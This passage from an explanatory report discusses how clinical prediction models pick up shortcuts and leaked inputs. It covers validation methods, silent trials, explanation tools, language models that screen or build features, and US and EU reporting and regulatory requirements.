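External validation and testing on later years can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of. The team freezes the model, applies it to patients from another site or a later period, and checks its calibration and how well it ranks patients by risk. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome, but the Indiana X-rays used to test the pneumonia networks included 39 such patients.

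A new test set exposes a shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the disease is different there. Müller and Berens' results show how different it may have to be. Their standard network had learned to use the patient's sex, yet it did as well on a balanced set with no link between sex and diagnosis as on the ordinary test images. A developer who compared those two scores would have concluded that the network didn't depend on sex. The dependence showed up only on the inverted set, where the link was reversed.

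A link rarely reverses so completely in real hospitals. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can build the reversed test set by selecting existing patients who break the pattern, such as those with a collapsed lung and no drain. Testing at several hospitals with different equipment and practices is more likely to reveal unsuspected shortcuts than testing at one. Testing on data from later years at the same hospital also helps when something changed in between, as when the Boston hospital replaced its record system in 2008.

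### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients in the hospital that plans to use it, but nobody caring for them sees its predictions. The team stores each prediction with the inputs the model received, then waits for the outcomes.

In 2021 Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a test on live data of a model that predicts infection with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. The AUROC was 0.767 on 26,864 live stays, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's research data. To find the cause, the researchers compared the live system's inputs with the research database's inputs for the same patients. Most of the gap came from differences between the two data sources, which a test on research data alone could not have found. Little of it came from changes in the patients or their care.

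A silent trial catches inputs that are missing, late or overwritten in live use, but it takes time to collect enough cases. A hospital with 2,000 stays a month and a sepsis rate of 5% sees 100 sepsis cases in a month, but it would need ten months to see 100 cases of an outcome that affects one patient in 200.

Running a model silently, without showing its predictions to clinicians, can't reveal what happens once they respond to those predictions. For example, an alert may prompt a doctor to place an order that then raises the patient's next score. Silent running also makes a model that copies clinicians look more useful than it is, because the clinicians are still acting without its help. The team should therefore evaluate only the predictions made before staff showed any sign of suspecting the condition. This method exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model.

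### Do explanations and clinicians catch bad inputs?

Many developers rely on explanation methods, which show how much each input or area of an image contributed to a prediction. These methods work reasonably well for finding strong leaks in tabular data. For example, a ranking of inputs was enough to reveal the blood pressure drugs in the Maine model.

Explanations of a network's predictions work badly for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to depend on features they had planted in images, including X-rays, and checked whether three types of explanation would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the planted feature was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also falsely indicated that a network relied on a planted feature. Ghitu and colleagues cite the further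 problem that two images that look identical can produce opposite explanations.

Clinicians did not make up for biased models in a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). The study gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the diagnosis. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the models they then saw were deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added heat maps showing that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The improvement of about two points from the heat maps was not statistically significant.

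The German physicians noticed bad inputs, which the clinicians in this experiment mostly failed to do, but the physicians had an easier task. They read the whole model before anyone used it, looking for faults, whereas the clinicians saw one case at a time while making a diagnosis. A hospital that relies on its doctors to notice bad inputs should therefore probably ask a few of them to review the model in advance, rather than expect everyone to spot problems on a ward round.

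### Language models that screen and build inputs

The main obstacle to reviewing inputs has been labour. At two minutes each, 13,233 inputs would take one person 441 hours, or 11 working weeks. A language model can process descriptions of all of them in a few hours at low cost.

Language models can help identify which inputs matter. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar gave GPT-4 only the names of the inputs and a description of the task, and it chose inputs about as well as standard methods, such as the lasso, that used patient data. In LLM-Lasso (2025), a language model reads medical literature and proposes a higher penalty for less plausible inputs, which makes the lasso more likely to drop them. The method then tests on the data how far to trust these penalties, which limits the damage when the language model is wrong.

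Language models can also build inputs. In 2025 Wang, Vallon and colleagues at Stanford had a team of language-model agents read clinical notes, decide what to extract and turn it into variables for predicting whether prostate cancer would return within five years. The AUROC was 0.761 with the agents' variables, 0.771 with variables that clinicians had extracted by hand and 0.691 with the structured data alone. The study had 147 patients, too few to distinguish the agents' result from the clinicians'. Its main result is that the agents needed no clinical expert.

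These studies measured how well the resulting inputs predict, which does not show whether they are harmful. For example, a good language model prompted for the best predictors of death should list palliative care. An agent that proposes features and keeps whichever raise the test score will keep features that leak the outcome, like any other automatic selection method. Safety reviewers have to check, for example, who creates an entry, when during the stay they create it, and whether a doctor must already suspect the outcome for the entry to exist.

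A hypothetical example shows how much time such a review could save. Suppose 130 of the 13,233 inputs are leaks, and a language model flags 90% of the leaks and 5% of the other inputs. It would flag 117 leaks and about 655 harmless inputs. A person could check those 772 inputs in 26 hours, compared with 441 hours for all 13,233, but 13 leaks would get through. The team can measure the real rates by adding known leaks to the list and counting how many the language model finds.

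A language model will do worst on inputs that reflect local habits. It can link a resuscitation order to a dying patient, but it cannot detect that one ward draws everybody's blood at 4 am unless someone writes that down. A vague input name, such as "flag 7", also gives it no useful information. The register of availability helps here too, because it supplies the missing facts.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

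TRIPOD+AI (Collins and colleagues, 2024), one of two guidelines for published prediction models, is a 27-item checklist for authors using regression or machine learning. Authors should explain how they chose the initial inputs, describe any selection before modelling, and define every input, including how and when it was measured. The checklist includes using all available inputs as one possible answer, so authors who do no selection can comply fully by saying so.

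PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies of prediction models, for example in a systematic review. It has 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated, and inputs are one of its four subject areas. The original 2019 version included questions on whether all inputs would be available when the model is meant to be used, and whether staff had assessed them without knowing the outcome. Billing codes fail on both questions. The 2019 version also discouraged choosing inputs by testing each one separately against the outcome, which is one form of curation.

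Neither guideline has legal force. Journals can insist on a completed checklist, but hospitals buy many models that nobody has published.

### What US regulators ask for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI in medical devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe a model's inputs and feature selection process, document the source of the training data, and keep the test data independent. The selection process can be automatic. The guidance also includes a sample model card, a short summary of a model for its users. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, and a manufacturer may justify another approach.

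Much clinical software falls outside FDA regulation. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A network that reads X-rays therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption, but a simple score with visible inputs may.

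The most detailed rule for predictive tools inside health record software came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies such software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, including its funding, intended use, training data, validation and known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The attributes that concern inputs most directly, listed in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), are whether the tool uses particular demographic data, social circumstances or health assessments. These categories are broad, so a hospital would not necessarily have learned from them that a sepsis model used antibiotic orders.

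ONC's new rule, HTI-5, abolishes the 31 attributes and the accompanying duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The old duties still apply until then.

ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule removed 14 (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). ONC still went ahead with its proposal to drop the model card requirement.

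ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Most public comments on the cards opposed the change. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. Others replied to ONC that the cards were really read by the hospital committees that choose and monitor software. This fits the evidence above on when clinicians catch bad inputs.

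For tools that the FDA doesn't review, the only remaining federal rule is the non-discrimination rule, Section 1557, which covers inputs such as race, sex and age but not a leaked billing code. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update, though small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get them.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

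The EU AI Act is the law that comes closest to regulating the choice of inputs. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems that triage emergency patients. Providers must manage their design choices, the origin of the data, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. They must also state what the data are meant to measure and look for biases and gaps. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

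The Act applies the word "relevant" to data sets rather than to each variable, so a provider could probably train on whole records by showing why they suit the purpose. Providers must also document their main design choices and the reasons for them. The checks described above would supply much of the necessary evidence.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than before. For stand-alone high-risk systems the date is now 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament says the delay is needed so that standards and support measures can be in place first.

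To check whether a model works worse for one ethnic group, a developer needs to know patients' ethnicity, which European privacy law strictly protects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a new amending law extends the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias.

The same privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already creates the strongest legal pressure to use fewer inputs, because its principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The regulation doesn't prescribe who should choose the variables or how, but a developer who wants to use all 13,233 may have to show that a few dozen would not be enough. One way to test this is to retrain the model without groups of inputs.
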